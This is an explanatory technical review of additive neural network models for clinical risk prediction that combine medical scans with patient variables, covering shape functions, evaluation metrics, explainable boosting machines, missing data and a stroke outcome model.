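# Additive neural networks for clinical prediction from images and patient data: building them, testing them and measuring what transparency costs

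## What an additive clinical model is

An additive clinical model estimates the probability of a medical outcome, such as death within a year or a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, by adding up one number for each thing known about the patient. Age supplies one number, blood pressure another, and a scan a third, after a neural network reduces the scan to a single score. The model then converts the total to a probability. Because the inputs are combined only by addition, a doctor can see how much each one raised or lowered the prediction for a given patient. Most neural networks that combine scans with patient records mix the inputs in shared layers, so they never compute a separate number for age.

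### The formula, worked for one patient

The adding happens in log-odds. If p is the probability of the outcome, the odds are p/(1−p), so a probability of 0.2 gives odds of 0.25, or one patient with the outcome for every four without it. The log-odds (or logit) are the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding probabilities directly would soon produce totals above 1 or below 0. Log-odds have no such limits. They are 0 at a probability of 0.5, negative below it and positive above it, and every total converts back to a legitimate probability. The general form is

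$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + g(\text{image})$$

where β₀ is a constant and the x_j are the clinical variables. Each f_j is a shape function: a curve that assigns a log-odds value to every value the variable can take. The last piece, g, is the image term. The value of one term for one patient is that input's contribution.

Take a patient with these contributions:

| | Log-odds | Effect on the odds |
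|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.0 | starts them at 0.14 |
| Age | +0.6 | × 1.82 |
| Blood pressure | −0.2 | × 0.82 |
| Scan | +0.9 | × 2.46 |
| Total | −0.7 | ends at 0.50 |

The probability is 1/(1 + e^0.7), about 0.33. Without the scan's contribution the total is −1.6 and the probability about 0.17. An odds ratio is one odds divided by another, here 0.50/0.20, or about 2.5, which is just e^0.9: adding on the log scale means multiplying the odds. (A trap for readers of the early literature: Ulloa Cerna, Pattichis and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Networks for Predicting Mortality Risk using Multi-modal Electronic Health Records*, derive the same multiplication but use "odds ratio" for p/(1−p) itself.)

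A scan score of +0.9 multiplies the odds by 2.5 for every patient, but the rise of 16 percentage points depends on the patient's other inputs. For someone whose other inputs put the log-odds at −5, the same scan raises the probability from 0.7% to 1.6%. Contributions in percentage points also depend on the order in which the inputs are added, which is a good reason to report them in log-odds or as odds ratios.

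The 0.17, which leaves out the scan's contribution, describes this patient with an average scan, because each contribution is measured relative to its average over the training patients. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) subtracts that average from each shape function and adds it to the constant. Some such rule is necessary because adding 1 to the age curve and subtracting 1 from the constant would change every patient's age contribution without changing any prediction. A model fitted to clinical variables alone would probably give a different figure, since its terms would pick up some of the information that the scan had supplied.

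### Interactions, and the models that allow them

An interaction is an effect of one input that depends on the value of another. Suppose a scan finding should add 0.9 at age 50 but only 0.3 at age 85. No age curve and image term can reproduce that in a purely additive model, which will add the same intermediate amount for the finding at both ages. An interaction between the image and a clinical variable is called cross-modal.

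The formula can include interactions by adding terms for pairs of variables, f_jk(x_j, x_k), as *Neural Additive Image Model* (2024) describes. One can still plot each term, as a surface instead of a curve. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of variables, as Wolf, Pölsterl and Wachinger (2023) point out in *Don't PANIC*. Their Alzheimer's model, PANIC, uses 41 clinical variables, which would make 820 pairs.

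Researchers usually compare an additive model with four others. The simplest is logistic regression, which is also additive because it is the formula above with a straight line for every shape function. Each variable has one coefficient β, and e^β is the odds ratio for a one-unit increase in that variable. Logistic regression cannot take a raw image as input, only measurements already made from it.

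A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is grown on a random resample of the patients, with a random choice of variables at each split. A tree that splits first on age and then, among older patients, on kidney function models an interaction between the two without anyone having to specify it beforehand.

Gradient boosting builds decision trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by the previous trees. Agarwal and colleagues use XGBoost, a common software package for this method, as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of their additive networks. Boosted trees can themselves form an additive model if each tree uses only one variable, and explainable boosting machines are built on that principle.

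When the data include a scan, an additive model is usually compared with a fusion model. *Multimodal Cross-Attention Deep Learning for Explainable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one. One network turns a brain MRI into 128 numbers, another turns seven clinical variables into 64, and a shared layer combines all 192 before the output. After that layer, no value comes from the scan alone or from the clinical variables alone.

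Researchers name these designs inconsistently. Brima and colleagues call theirs "late" fusion. Farhadizadeh, Weymann and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and proposed solutions in modeling multimodal medical data*, would class it as intermediate fusion, the most common type in their review (39 of 69 studies). They use "late" for combining the finished predictions of separate models. An additive model resembles late fusion in their sense, except that training usually fits all its terms together.

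How much a model loses by forbidding the mixing of sources depends on how much they interact, which has to be measured on data for each disease. Nawaz, Edinat and colleagues (2026), in *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, argue that combining sources is "not just additive but synergistic" because the probability of disease given all sources together does not equal the product of the probabilities given each source alone. That inequality is correct, but it can hold without any interaction. For example, if a disease has a prevalence of one half and two tests with unrelated errors each put a patient's probability of disease at 0.8, together they give odds of 4 × 4 = 16, or a probability of 0.94. The product of the two probabilities is 0.64, so the inequality holds even though the log-odds add.

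### AUC, log-loss and calibration

Five patients are enough to show how the three usual measures differ. The last column shows the same model's probabilities, each divided by ten.

| Patient | Outcome occurred | Model | Model ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| 2 | yes | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| 3 | no | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 4 | no | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 5 | no | 0.10 | 0.010 |

The AUC is the proportion of pairs, each made up of one patient with the outcome and one without, in which the patient with the outcome has the higher predicted probability. The model ranks five of the six pairs here correctly and fails on patients 2 and 3, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Dividing every probability by ten doesn't change the ranking, so the AUC stays at 0.83. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Performance evaluation of predictive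 AI models to support medical decisions*, using a model for ovarian tumours. If its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUC would be unchanged, but even a woman at extreme risk would be advised against advanced surgery.

Log-loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened to each patient. Lower is better. The model scores 0.43 and its shrunken copy 1.17. Two in five patients have the outcome, and giving everyone a probability of 0.4 would score 0.67, so the copy is worse than having no model. Confident errors dominate the average. For a patient who turns out to have the outcome, a predicted probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, compared with 0.9 for a probability of 0.4.

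Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should have the outcome. In the table, two of the five patients had the outcome. The model's probabilities sum to 2.0, which matches that count, while the copy's sum to 0.2. Five patients are too few to check calibration beyond this total.

A model with a high AUC can still be poorly calibrated. The ovarian tumour model had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women, but 23% more of them had malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk with nearly equal AUCs, 0.771 and 0.776. At a risk threshold of 20%, the first, which was well calibrated, would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment. The second overestimated risk and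 would select 206. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, reports that calibration is the measure that studies of machine-learning models most often omit.

Miscalibration in an additive model can be traced to parts of its formula. If the probabilities are consistently too high or too low, the constant may be all that needs changing. If they are too extreme, the contributions are too large, even though they add up correctly. The 2019 paper also describes a logistic regression for coronary artery disease that had a calibration slope of 0.63 on 4,888 new patients in Innsbruck, where 1 is ideal. Fitting the model to these patients would require multiplying its log-odds by 0.63 and adding a new constant. A displayed contribution of +0.9 should therefore have been about +0.57, an odds ratio of 1.8 instead of 2.5.

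### What the sum guarantees

A model is interpretable by design when its own calculation is the explanation. Logistic regression and any model of the form above meet this definition because the contributions sum exactly to the log-odds, and a given age contributes the same amount whatever the other inputs are. Agarwal and colleagues therefore call the plotted shape functions an "exact description" of how the model arrives at a prediction.

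A post-hoc explanation uses a second method to estimate which inputs mattered to a finished model. SHAP does this for clinical variables by averaging how the output changes as inputs enter in different combinations. Grad-CAM does it for images by using gradients inside the network to mark influential regions. SHAP values add up to the prediction by construction, so a bar chart of them doesn't prove that the underlying model is additive. That depends on the architecture, especially on what comes after the separate terms. *FlagGAM* (2026) presents a model that builds its terms from simple rules, and acknowledges that a variant passing the same rules to a more flexible final stage is no longer fully additive.

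Wolf and colleagues object to post-hoc methods because different ones can give vastly different explanations of the same network. But Brima and colleagues found that two such methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, ranked their clinical variables almost identically (rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.96 in two cohorts), though this was a fairly easy test, with seven variables and one dominant cognitive score.

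A feature's contribution in an additive model accurately shows how the model uses that feature, but it is not the feature's causal effect on the disease. In PANIC, for example, the curve for age slopes slightly downward, so being older mostly lowers the predicted log-odds of Alzheimer's disease, even though age is the strongest known risk factor for dementia. This is probably because the model also uses the brain scan and the volume of the hippocampus, which reflect much of what ageing does to the brain, and because the patients and healthy controls in the data had nearly the same mean age (74.5 and 73.5).

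The sum also doesn't explain how the image term was calculated. We know exactly how much the scan added, say 0.9, but not why, because that value comes from a convolutional network, the standard kind for images, which is hard to interpret unless the designer adds a way to do so. *Explainability in mulimodal deep transformation models for stroke outcome prediction* (Herzog, Brändli and colleagues, 2025) reports readable coefficients for the clinical variables of 407 patients with a stroke or transient ischaemic attack, but still relies on Grad-CAM to interpret how the model uses the scans.

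Their maps also show why the split between inputs is not unique. When the scan was the only input, the maps for patients with a predicted bad outcome highlighted frontal brain regions known to change with age. These regions disappeared from the maps once the model included age as a separate variable, because the scan had been serving as a proxy for age. Wherever a scan and a clinical variable carry the same information, some of the contribution can move from one term to the other with almost no change in the predictions. As *deepregression* (2021), a software package for models of this kind, notes, a clinical coefficient therefore keeps its usual interpretation, but only for a given image.

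### Where these models come from

Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, started from logistic regression and related methods and replaced each predictor's linear term with a smooth curve whose shape was not fixed in advance. They estimated the curves one at a time by repeatedly smoothing a scatterplot, and tried the method on binary outcomes and survival data. Smooth curves tend to flatten genuine jumps, and later versions built the shape functions from boosted trees instead.

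Neural versions appeared between 2019 and 2021. Ulloa Cerna and colleagues gave each clinical variable its own polynomial and added a score from a heart ultrasound video, so these models included an image term almost from the start. Agarwal and colleagues gave each variable its own small network and called the result a neural additive model, a name that is still used. *deepregression* made it routine to add an image network's output to ordinary regression terms.

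Since then, most work has gone into the image term. *Deep transformation models for functional outcome prediction after acute ischemic stroke* (2022) added brain scans to a model with readable clinical coefficients and found no substantial evidence that the combination predicted better than clinical data alone. A year later, PANIC replaced the opaque image score with similarities to prototypes, which are stored patterns from training images. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) describes similar work that combines the output of an image network with Cox regression, the standard model for time until an event.

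Some designs from 2026 let the inputs mix again but keep the mixed part visible. *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (2026) gives each source and each combination of sources its own route, with a weight one can inspect for each patient. *Conditional Evidence Reconstruction and Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Diagnosis* (2026) computes a probability as an exact weighted sum over branches that each read one or several sources. It then uses a rule chosen by the designers to divide the contributions of the branches with several sources among those sources.

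## Building the terms for clinical variables

Every clinical variable in the sum needs a shape function f_j, and the model builder must choose how flexible to make it. A straight line takes one number to describe, while a step function built from boosted trees can take hundreds. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) shows linear models as a subset of additive models. A flexible function can therefore approximate a simple one when the true relationship is simple, but with few patients it will also fit noise.

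### Lines, polynomials and splines

The simplest choice is f_j(x) = β_j x, which makes the clinical part of the model a logistic regression. Fitting it means finding the coefficients with the lowest log-loss on the training patients. There is normally only one solution, so two people with the same data get the same model. If the age coefficient is 0.05 per year, ten more years add 0.5 to the log-odds and multiply the odds by 1.65, whether the patient is 40 or 80. A linear term can't represent a risk that rises at both extremes. Very slow and very fast heart rates are both dangerous, for example, but a straight line fitted to that U-shaped risk can come out nearly flat, as if heart rate didn't matter. Linear terms also overfit when there are many variables and few events (patients who had the outcome). Penalizing the squared coefficients reduces overfitting by shrinking them towards zero.

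A polynomial, f_j(x) = β_j1 x + β_j2 x² + β_j3 x³, can fit a curved relationship, and ordinary logistic regression software can estimate it once x² and x³ are added as columns. Ulloa Cerna and colleagues used polynomial terms in their mortality models. However, every patient influences the whole curve, so a few extreme creatinine values can distort it in the normal range. Outside the range of observed values, the cubic part dominates and the contribution rises or falls steeply.

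Splines avoid most of this by joining short polynomial pieces at points known as knots:

$$f_j(x) = \sum_k \beta_{jk} B_k(x)$$

In the usual version, each B_k is a fixed bump that covers only part of the range, so an outlier at one end has little effect on the curve at the other. Fitting minimises the log-loss plus λ∫f_j″(x)²dx, a penalty on curvature. A very large λ produces a straight line, while a λ near zero allows the curve to overfit individual patients' data. Four or five knots are enough for a U-shape or a plateau.

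Splines still flatten sudden jumps. Agarwal and colleagues found several such jumps in intensive-care data, where the risk of death dropped slightly at systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors start stronger treatment at those round numbers. Some evidence suggests that splines lose accuracy in practice. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) ranked six models by absolute error on small regression datasets. A spline package had an average rank of 4.65, behind plain linear regression at 4.33, while boosted step functions with the same interaction terms reached 2.26. Much of the spline package's poor ranking may come from how it sets its smoothing.

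### Neural additive models

A neural additive model uses a separate small network for each f_j. The network takes one number, such as age, and returns that variable's contribution. Agarwal and colleagues tried networks with three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, and networks with a single layer of 1,024. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues, 2026) counts 6,721 parameters in its version of the three-layer network, so 50 clinical variables need about 336,000. Nobody has to read these parameters, because each network has only one input and its output can be plotted over the variable's whole range.

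For each batch of patients, gradient descent adjusts all the networks at once to lower the log-loss of their summed prediction. Training them separately makes that prediction inaccurate when variables are correlated. For example, if age and kidney function both predict death, and older patients have worse kidney function, each network trained alone learns the shared part of the risk, and adding their outputs counts it twice.

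*The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) measured how much training the networks separately increases error on California house prices. Separately trained networks, combined with fitted weights, had a mean squared error of 0.499, compared with 0.388 for joint training. Backfitting, an older method that refits one curve at a time to whatever the others leave unexplained, reached 0.380, and its difference from joint training is within the noise.

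With K variables and N patients, the training objective is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\text{log-loss}_i + \frac{\lambda_1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x_{ik})^2\Big] + \lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where θ stands for all the network weights. The λ₁ part is the output penalty. It holds each contribution near zero unless the data justify something larger, so an uninformative variable ends up with a flat curve. The λ₂ part is weight decay, which discourages steep curves.

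Two kinds of dropout further regularize the model. Ordinary dropout switches off random units inside a network during training. Feature dropout switches off a variable's entire network for a training step, which tends to spread an effect across correlated variables instead of assigning it to one. Concurvity needs stronger remedies than this. In the intensive-care model, the tuned settings were an output penalty of 0.3 and a feature dropout rate of zero.

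#### ExU and ReLU units

A ReLU, the standard hidden unit, outputs max(0, wx + b): zero up to some point and a straight line after it. A sharp jump requires very large weights, which gradient descent is slow to reach, so ReLU networks tend to produce smooth curves. Agarwal and colleagues therefore introduced the exp-centred unit, or ExU, here with its output capped at 1:

$$h(x) = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ e^{w}(x-b))\big)$$

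Because w is an exponent, a modest weight gives a steep slope. w starts at around 3 to 4, giving slopes of 20 to 55, so the unit's output rises from 0 to 1 as the scaled input moves by only 0.02 to 0.05. A layer of a thousand such units is close to a step function.

To show the difference, they built a dataset with 100 values of x, gave each a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and drew 100 outcomes at each value. After 10,000 passes through the data, a network of 1,024 ReLU units still fitted a fairly smooth curve, while the ExU network followed the jumps between neighbouring values. Those jumps were random, so the test measures the ability to overfit. On the intensive-care data, both kinds of unit had an AUC of about 0.829, and the ExU curves were more jagged. ExU did help on a large credit-fraud dataset (0.980 compared with 0.974). Kishimoto and colleagues went back to ReLU, which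 is the better default for a clinical model unless there is reason to expect real thresholds.

#### Ensembles and uncertainty bands

Two training runs with different random starting weights can produce different curves but equally good predictions. The usual remedy is to train many copies and average them. Agarwal and colleagues averaged 20 for their accuracy results, each with a different split between training and validation patients. In some plots they drew 100 copies as thin lines over a background shaded by the amount of data. Where the lines spread apart, usually at the extremes of a laboratory value, the curve isn't reliable. The spread is not a confidence interval, because the copies share most of their patients. The ensemble has to average log-odds rather than probabilities, because an average of probabilities is no longer an exact sum of contributions.

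A neural basis model replaces the separate networks with one shared network, which turns any input value x into perhaps 100 outputs h_k(x). Each variable has its own weights a_jk on these outputs, so that f_j(x) = Σ_k a_jk h_k(x). This is much like a spline whose basis functions are learned. Kishimoto and colleagues count about 69,000 parameters for 50 variables, a fifth of the total for separate networks.

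#### The original clinical results

Agarwal and colleagues tested their model on deaths in the MIMIC-II intensive-care database, with 17 clinical variables and five-fold cross-validation.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 0.768 |
| Logistic regression | 0.791 |
| Neural additive model | 0.830 |
| Unrestricted deep network | 0.832 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.835 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 |

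The standard deviations across folds were 0.006 to 0.009, so the middle three are indistinguishable. (The paper's text calls the measure the area under the precision–recall curve, but values this high for intensive-care deaths look like the ordinary AUC.) Replacing straight lines with curves gained 0.039, nearly three times the 0.014 gap that remained between the neural additive model and XGBoost. The authors also showed the curves to a doctor, and some surprising shapes turned out to be plausible. For example, patients with AIDS had a lower risk than others because AIDS is one of the less dangerous reasons for being in intensive care.

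### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) cuts each variable's range into bins and stores one log-odds value per bin. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, write the shape function as

$$f_j(x) = \sum_k \theta_{jk}\,\mathbf{1}\{b_{jk} < x \le b_{j,k+1}\}$$

where the b's are the bin edges and θ_jk is the value for bin k. Making a prediction means looking up one value in each table and adding them.

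Boosting fills in the tables, starting with every value at zero. The algorithm takes the first variable, finds the single cut that best separates patients whose risk the model currently underestimates from those whose risk it overestimates, and adjusts the values on each side slightly to reduce the error. Then it does the same for the next variable. Suppose the model predicts a 20% risk of death for patients over 80, but 30% of them die. The full correction would be about 0.10/(0.20 × 0.80) = 0.63 log-odds. At the default learning rate of 0.015, the age table's value for those patients rises by only 0.009, and the algorithm can use every other variable to reduce the remaining error before it returns to age. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the documentation of the standard software, describes the rate as low enough that the order of the variables doesn't matter.

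According to InterpretML's *Hyperparameters*, training stops when the error on a held-out 15% of patients no longer improves, and by default the software repeats training on 14 resamples and averages the results. Each variable can have up to 1,024 bins, each with its own value, so an EBM can represent sudden jumps. It can also overfit in the tails, where a leaf may contain as few as four patients, and its curve for a smooth trend is a series of steps.

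Which form fits better depends on the variable. When Di Cecco predicted the strength of concrete, which depends on thresholds, boosted one-split trees had a mean squared error of 32, compared with 48 to 80 for the additive networks. For the age of abalone, where the relationships are smooth, the best additive network did slightly better than the trees (4.4 compared with 4.7). The choice hardly mattered on small clinical datasets, where the additive models were too close to rank and the nominal winner changed when Di Cecco went from three random seeds to ten. For 303 patients tested for heart disease, the additive models had log-losses between 0.35 and 0.41, compared with 0.64 for an unrestricted network. For 768 women tested for diabetes, the additive models had log-losses of about 0.48, compared with about 0.57 for the unrestricted network. Di Cecco states that every additive model beat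 the unrestricted network on all three clinical datasets, but in the paper's own table boosted trees did slightly worse than the network on diabetes progression (0.332 compared with 0.320). Di Cecco didn't include a logistic regression, so we can't tell from these results whether datasets this small need curves at all.

Gradient descent can train linear, spline and neural terms together with an image network, but it can't train the trees in an EBM, so an EBM has to take the scan's score from an image network that has already been trained.

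### Categories, units and constraints

A categorical variable such as admission type needs one value per category, whatever form the other terms take. In a regression or neural model, this usually means one yes/no column per category. Plots and tables should show those columns as a single term, because their separate values depend on the reference category. Rare categories overfit easily, and by default an EBM pools those with fewer than ten patients. For a yes/no variable, the form doesn't matter, because a line and a step function can fit the same two values.

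Neural networks and penalised regressions also need inputs standardised by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the training standard deviation. Otherwise the penalty would depend on whether the laboratory reports in milligrams or micromoles. A strongly skewed measurement such as bilirubin is best put on a log scale first. Trees don't need these steps, because any rescaling that preserves the order of the values leaves the possible splits of the patients unchanged. Plots should use the original units.

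Many clinical relationships should run in one direction, and InterpretML can force a curve to only rise or only fall. This removes implausible wiggles, but it can also remove real information. In the intensive-care model, risk rose with bilirubin and then fell above 50, and it also fell for urea above 175. Agarwal and colleagues attribute both falls to dialysis and other intensive treatment. A model meant to predict deaths under current care should keep them. However, a reader could easily conclude that very high urea is safe, which is a reason to impose the constraint or at least label the curve.

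A model with fewer terms is easier to read, but boosting alone doesn't keep the number of terms small, because it eventually splits on almost every variable. One remedy is an L0 penalty, which adds the same amount to the loss for every non-zero coefficient, regardless of its size. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values*, build step functions this way, and a variable drops out of the model if it doesn't improve the fit enough to offset its penalty.

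### Missing values

Clinical tables have many missing values, and imputation, the standard way to fill them in, undermines the additive structure. In a simple example from McTavish and colleagues, the software replaces a missing x₃ with x₁ + 2x₂. The third term then becomes f₃(x₁ + 2x₂), a function of two other variables. For that patient, the plotted curves of x₁ and x₂ no longer show the full effect of those variables on the prediction.

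A better approach is to learn a value for "missing". With r_j = 1 when variable j is missing and 0 otherwise, the term becomes

$$(1-r_j)\,f_j(x_j) + r_j\,m_j$$

where m_j is one extra parameter. The patient's table then has a line reading, say, "lactate not measured: −0.3". This often improves predictions, because doctors tend not to order a test for someone who looks well. McTavish and colleagues prove that even perfect imputation can reduce the best achievable accuracy, since it erases the fact that the value was missing.

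EBMs give missing entries their own bin by default. *ebm*, the manual page for the R version, warns that this can overfit when only a few values are missing. Chen and colleagues also use the bin to test whether values are missing completely at random. If they are, the patients without them are a random sample and their average contribution should be zero, so a significant departure from zero is evidence that the values are not missing completely at random. In simulations where missingness depended on other variables, the test detected this in about 90% of datasets.

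The same paper shows the risk of not checking how missing values were coded. In a pneumonia dataset, 91% of patients had a missing heart rate coded as zero, apparently because staff wrote down only abnormal values. No patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125. The EBM interpolated between the dangerous extremes on either side of this range and gave every normal heart rate a contribution of +0.22, while the zeros received −0.04. A hospital using this model that did record normal heart rates would overestimate the odds of death for most of its patients by about 30%. Chen and colleagues corrected the curve by hand, setting the empty range to roughly the same contribution as the zeros. Previous users of the dataset had not noticed the problem. A random forest or an ordinary network would probably have made the same error, but it would have been hidden.

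Filling in missing values with the mean leaves a different artefact in the risk curve. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, risk dipped suddenly where the ratio of blood oxygen to inhaled oxygen was 332. This was the mean ratio, which had been assigned to the many patients without a measurement.

McTavish and colleagues go further and let the other curves change when a variable is missing. For example, blood pressure might need more weight when lactate is unavailable. This takes one adjustment for every ordered pair of variables, so a model with 50 variables has 50 curves, 50 missing-value terms and 2,450 possible adjustments. With ten thresholds per curve, the number of coefficients rises from 501 to 25,051. Such a model is readable only because the L0 penalty limits how many of these coefficients are nonzero.

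### Pairwise terms

Pairwise terms f_jk(x_j, x_k) are usually drawn as heat maps. The builder has to choose which pairs to include, because fifty variables give 1,225 possible pairs, and one small network per pair would bring a neural additive model to about 8.6 million parameters. Kishimoto and colleagues could not run a model with every pair for more than about 100 variables on a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory.

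EBM software selects pairs of variables with a method called FAST, which fits the single-variable curves first, measures how much each pair could reduce the remaining error, and keeps the highest-ranked pairs. The default for classification is three times as many pairs as variables, so a 50-variable model has 150 heat maps. The InterpretML documentation recommends choosing the number of pairs for readability and dropping the less important ones afterwards.

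Kishimoto and colleagues choose the variables during training. Each input to a term starts as a weighted blend of all the variables, and over the first 4,000 steps the weights concentrate on a single variable. On a dataset with 4,296 variables, accuracy rose from 0.771 for the plain neural additive model to 0.801 with 500 single terms and 500 pairs, while XGBoost reached 0.820. Their six datasets had 561 to 5,000 variables, and logistic regression was the most accurate model on two of them. They report that the advantage fades below 100 variables, a range that includes most clinical tables, and they leave medical data to future work.

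Jia and colleagues get their candidate interactions from TabPFN, a large foundation model pretrained on synthetic tables that can predict on a new table without further training. Their method, TabDistill, applies TabPFN to the data, estimates which combinations of variables drive each prediction, and passes the most frequent combinations to an EBM. They compared nine selection methods, seven of them versions of TabDistill, on 44 classification datasets. When the EBM was allowed one interaction, TabDistill had a better average rank by AUC than FAST (2.80 against 4.05). With five interactions, they were level (4.11 and 4.00). TabDistill was also more stable on regression data. With 200 samples, it recovered 82% of the interactions it had selected with 500, compared with 55% for FAST. These datasets had fewer than ten variables, and so at most 36 pairs, which makes them a weak test for a search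 among 1,225 pairs. Average ranks also don't show how large the differences in accuracy were.

Choosing the pairs with the largest measured interaction is risky. Di Cecco trained unrestricted networks, measured how strongly each variable interacted with the rest, and then penalised all interactions to see which remained. Over 20 runs on four non-clinical datasets, the rank correlation between an interaction's initial size and whether it remained averaged only 0.25.

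Koike (2026), in *BAM*, accepts the pairs but objects to their shapes. EBM surfaces can be so irregular that nobody can check them against medical knowledge. A bivariate additive model replaces each surface with a single smooth hill or valley:

$$f(x_j, x_k) = a\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\Big[\big(\tfrac{h_1}{s_1}\big)^2+\big(\tfrac{h_2}{s_2}\big)^2\Big]\Big)$$

Here h₁ and h₂ are distances from the hill's centre along two rotated axes, and the widths s₁ and s₂ can each differ on either side of it. Eight numbers describe the hill: its height, the two coordinates of its centre, an angle and four widths. Training also selects the two variables. Koike compared a model of 15 hills with EBMs on six datasets, three of which are shown here. The diabetes data are 70,692 health-survey records with 21 variables.

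| | Diabetes (AUC, higher is better) | Bicycle rentals (error, lower is better) | House prices (error, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.825 | 141.9 | 0.728 |
| EBM, single terms only | 0.829 | 99.8 | 0.550 |
| Bivariate additive model | 0.824 | 66.0 | 0.589 |
| EBM with pairs | 0.831 | 49.4 | 0.462 |

Adding pairwise terms halves the EBM's error for bicycle rentals. For diabetes, they raise the AUC by 0.002, and Koike's setting of five pairs per variable adds 105 surfaces, half of all possible ones. The single-variable curves also improve little on logistic regression for diabetes, probably because 14 of the 21 variables are yes/no answers. The 15 hills do no better than logistic regression.

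Pairs also make a model harder to read, even when their shapes are simple. Once age appears in a pair, a patient no longer has a single age contribution. In Koike's three-hill example, which predicts survival on the Titanic, two of the hills involve sex, so the effect of being female is the sum of its effects in both, given the passenger's class and family size. If a model also has single-variable curves, part of the age curve can move into a surface without changing any prediction. The usual convention prevents this by making each surface average zero along each of its variables, so that it contains only what the curves can't express.

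### Choosing a form

The number of events, or of non-events if those are rarer, is a better guide than the number of patients to how flexible the terms can be. A dataset of 10,000 patients with a 1% death rate has only 100 deaths. An old rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have at least ten events per coefficient. With 150 events and ten continuous variables, linear terms leave 15 events per coefficient. Four-knot splines with straight ends need three coefficients per variable, which leaves five events per coefficient. Neural and boosted terms have no comparable count, because penalties and early stopping limit their flexibility. The ranges below are therefore a judgement, and their exact cut-offs don't come from an experiment.

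| Events in the training data | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|
| Under 100 | Linear terms for a few variables chosen in advance, with shrinkage |
| 100 to 500 | Linear terms, with splines where medicine predicts a curve, as for heart rate or temperature |
| 500 to 2,000 | Splines, small ReLU networks or an EBM for all continuous variables, and at most one or two pairs chosen in advance |
| Over 2,000 | The same, plus up to about ten selected pairs if they lower the log-loss on held-out patients |

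Di Cecco's results on a few hundred patients suggest that well-restrained flexible terms can still predict acceptably below these ranges, but the curves become unreliable before the predictions do. Refitting the model on several random resamples of the patients and overlaying the curves shows how stable they are. If the curve for a variable changes direction from one resample to the next, a simpler form is better for that variable, even when the AUC stays the same.

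## Adding a scan as a single score

Each term described so far takes a single number or category. The MRI scans in the main study below have 128 × 128 × 28 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), or about 459,000 values, far too many to give each its own curve. The simplest way to include such a scan is to reduce it to one number with a convolutional network and add that number to the sum in an otherwise ordinary regression.

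Only the end of a scan classifier has to change, so that it outputs a single unbounded number in log-odds instead of a probability. The network in *Deep transformation models for functional outcome prediction after acute ischemic stroke* has four convolutional blocks, which detect local patterns while shrinking the volume, then two layers of 128 units and one output. Unlike a fusion model, it takes no clinical variables into its later layers, so its output depends on the scan alone.

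### The stroke model

That study comes from a group in Zurich that predicts how disabled patients will be three months after a stroke. The outcome is the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Neurologists usually split it into favourable (0 to 2) and unfavourable (3 to 6). The group's deep transformation models have the form

$$h(y \mid B, x) = \theta(y) - \eta(B) - x^\top\beta, \qquad P(Y \le y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-h}}$$

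where B is the brain scan, η(B) is the network's score for it, and x⊤β is the usual sum of coefficients times clinical variables. The constant has become a set of six cut points θ(y), one for each boundary between neighbouring levels of the scale.

The minus signs are there because h is the log-odds of an outcome at or below y, the better end of the scale, so subtracting a positive contribution raises the odds of a worse outcome. Brändli, Schneeberger and colleagues (2025), in *Going beyond explainability in multi-modal stroke outcome prediction models*, instead write the clinical part with a plus sign, so a positive β in their formula favours a good outcome. Checking the sign convention first helps avoid misreading a table of coefficients.

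With no inputs, the cut points reproduce how often each outcome occurred. The table starts with the outcomes of the 407 Zurich patients, then adds an invented scan contribution of 0.9, with all clinical contributions at zero.

| Outcome | Cut point | No inputs | Scan contributes 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No symptoms (0) | −0.19 | 45% | 25% |
| Favourable (0 to 2) | 1.49 | 82% | 64% |
| Alive (0 to 5) | 2.73 | 94% | 86% |

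The scan multiplies the odds of a worse outcome by 2.46 in every row. Statisticians call this assumption proportional odds. Under it, a scan that doubles the odds of disability must also double the odds of death. *Interpretable Neural Causal Models with TRAM-DAGs* (2025) shows that the same interpretation applies to continuous outcomes, with every possible value serving as a threshold.

Training minimises the log-loss of the level each patient reached. The probability of that level is the difference between two neighbouring values of P(Y ≤ y). Training on all seven levels helps even when only the two-way prediction is needed. An image network that the Zurich group trained on favourable versus unfavourable outcomes predicted about as well as a model with no inputs. The same network trained on all seven levels did better on the two-way task. Only 75 of the patients had an unfavourable outcome,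 so the network needed the extra information in the finer grades.

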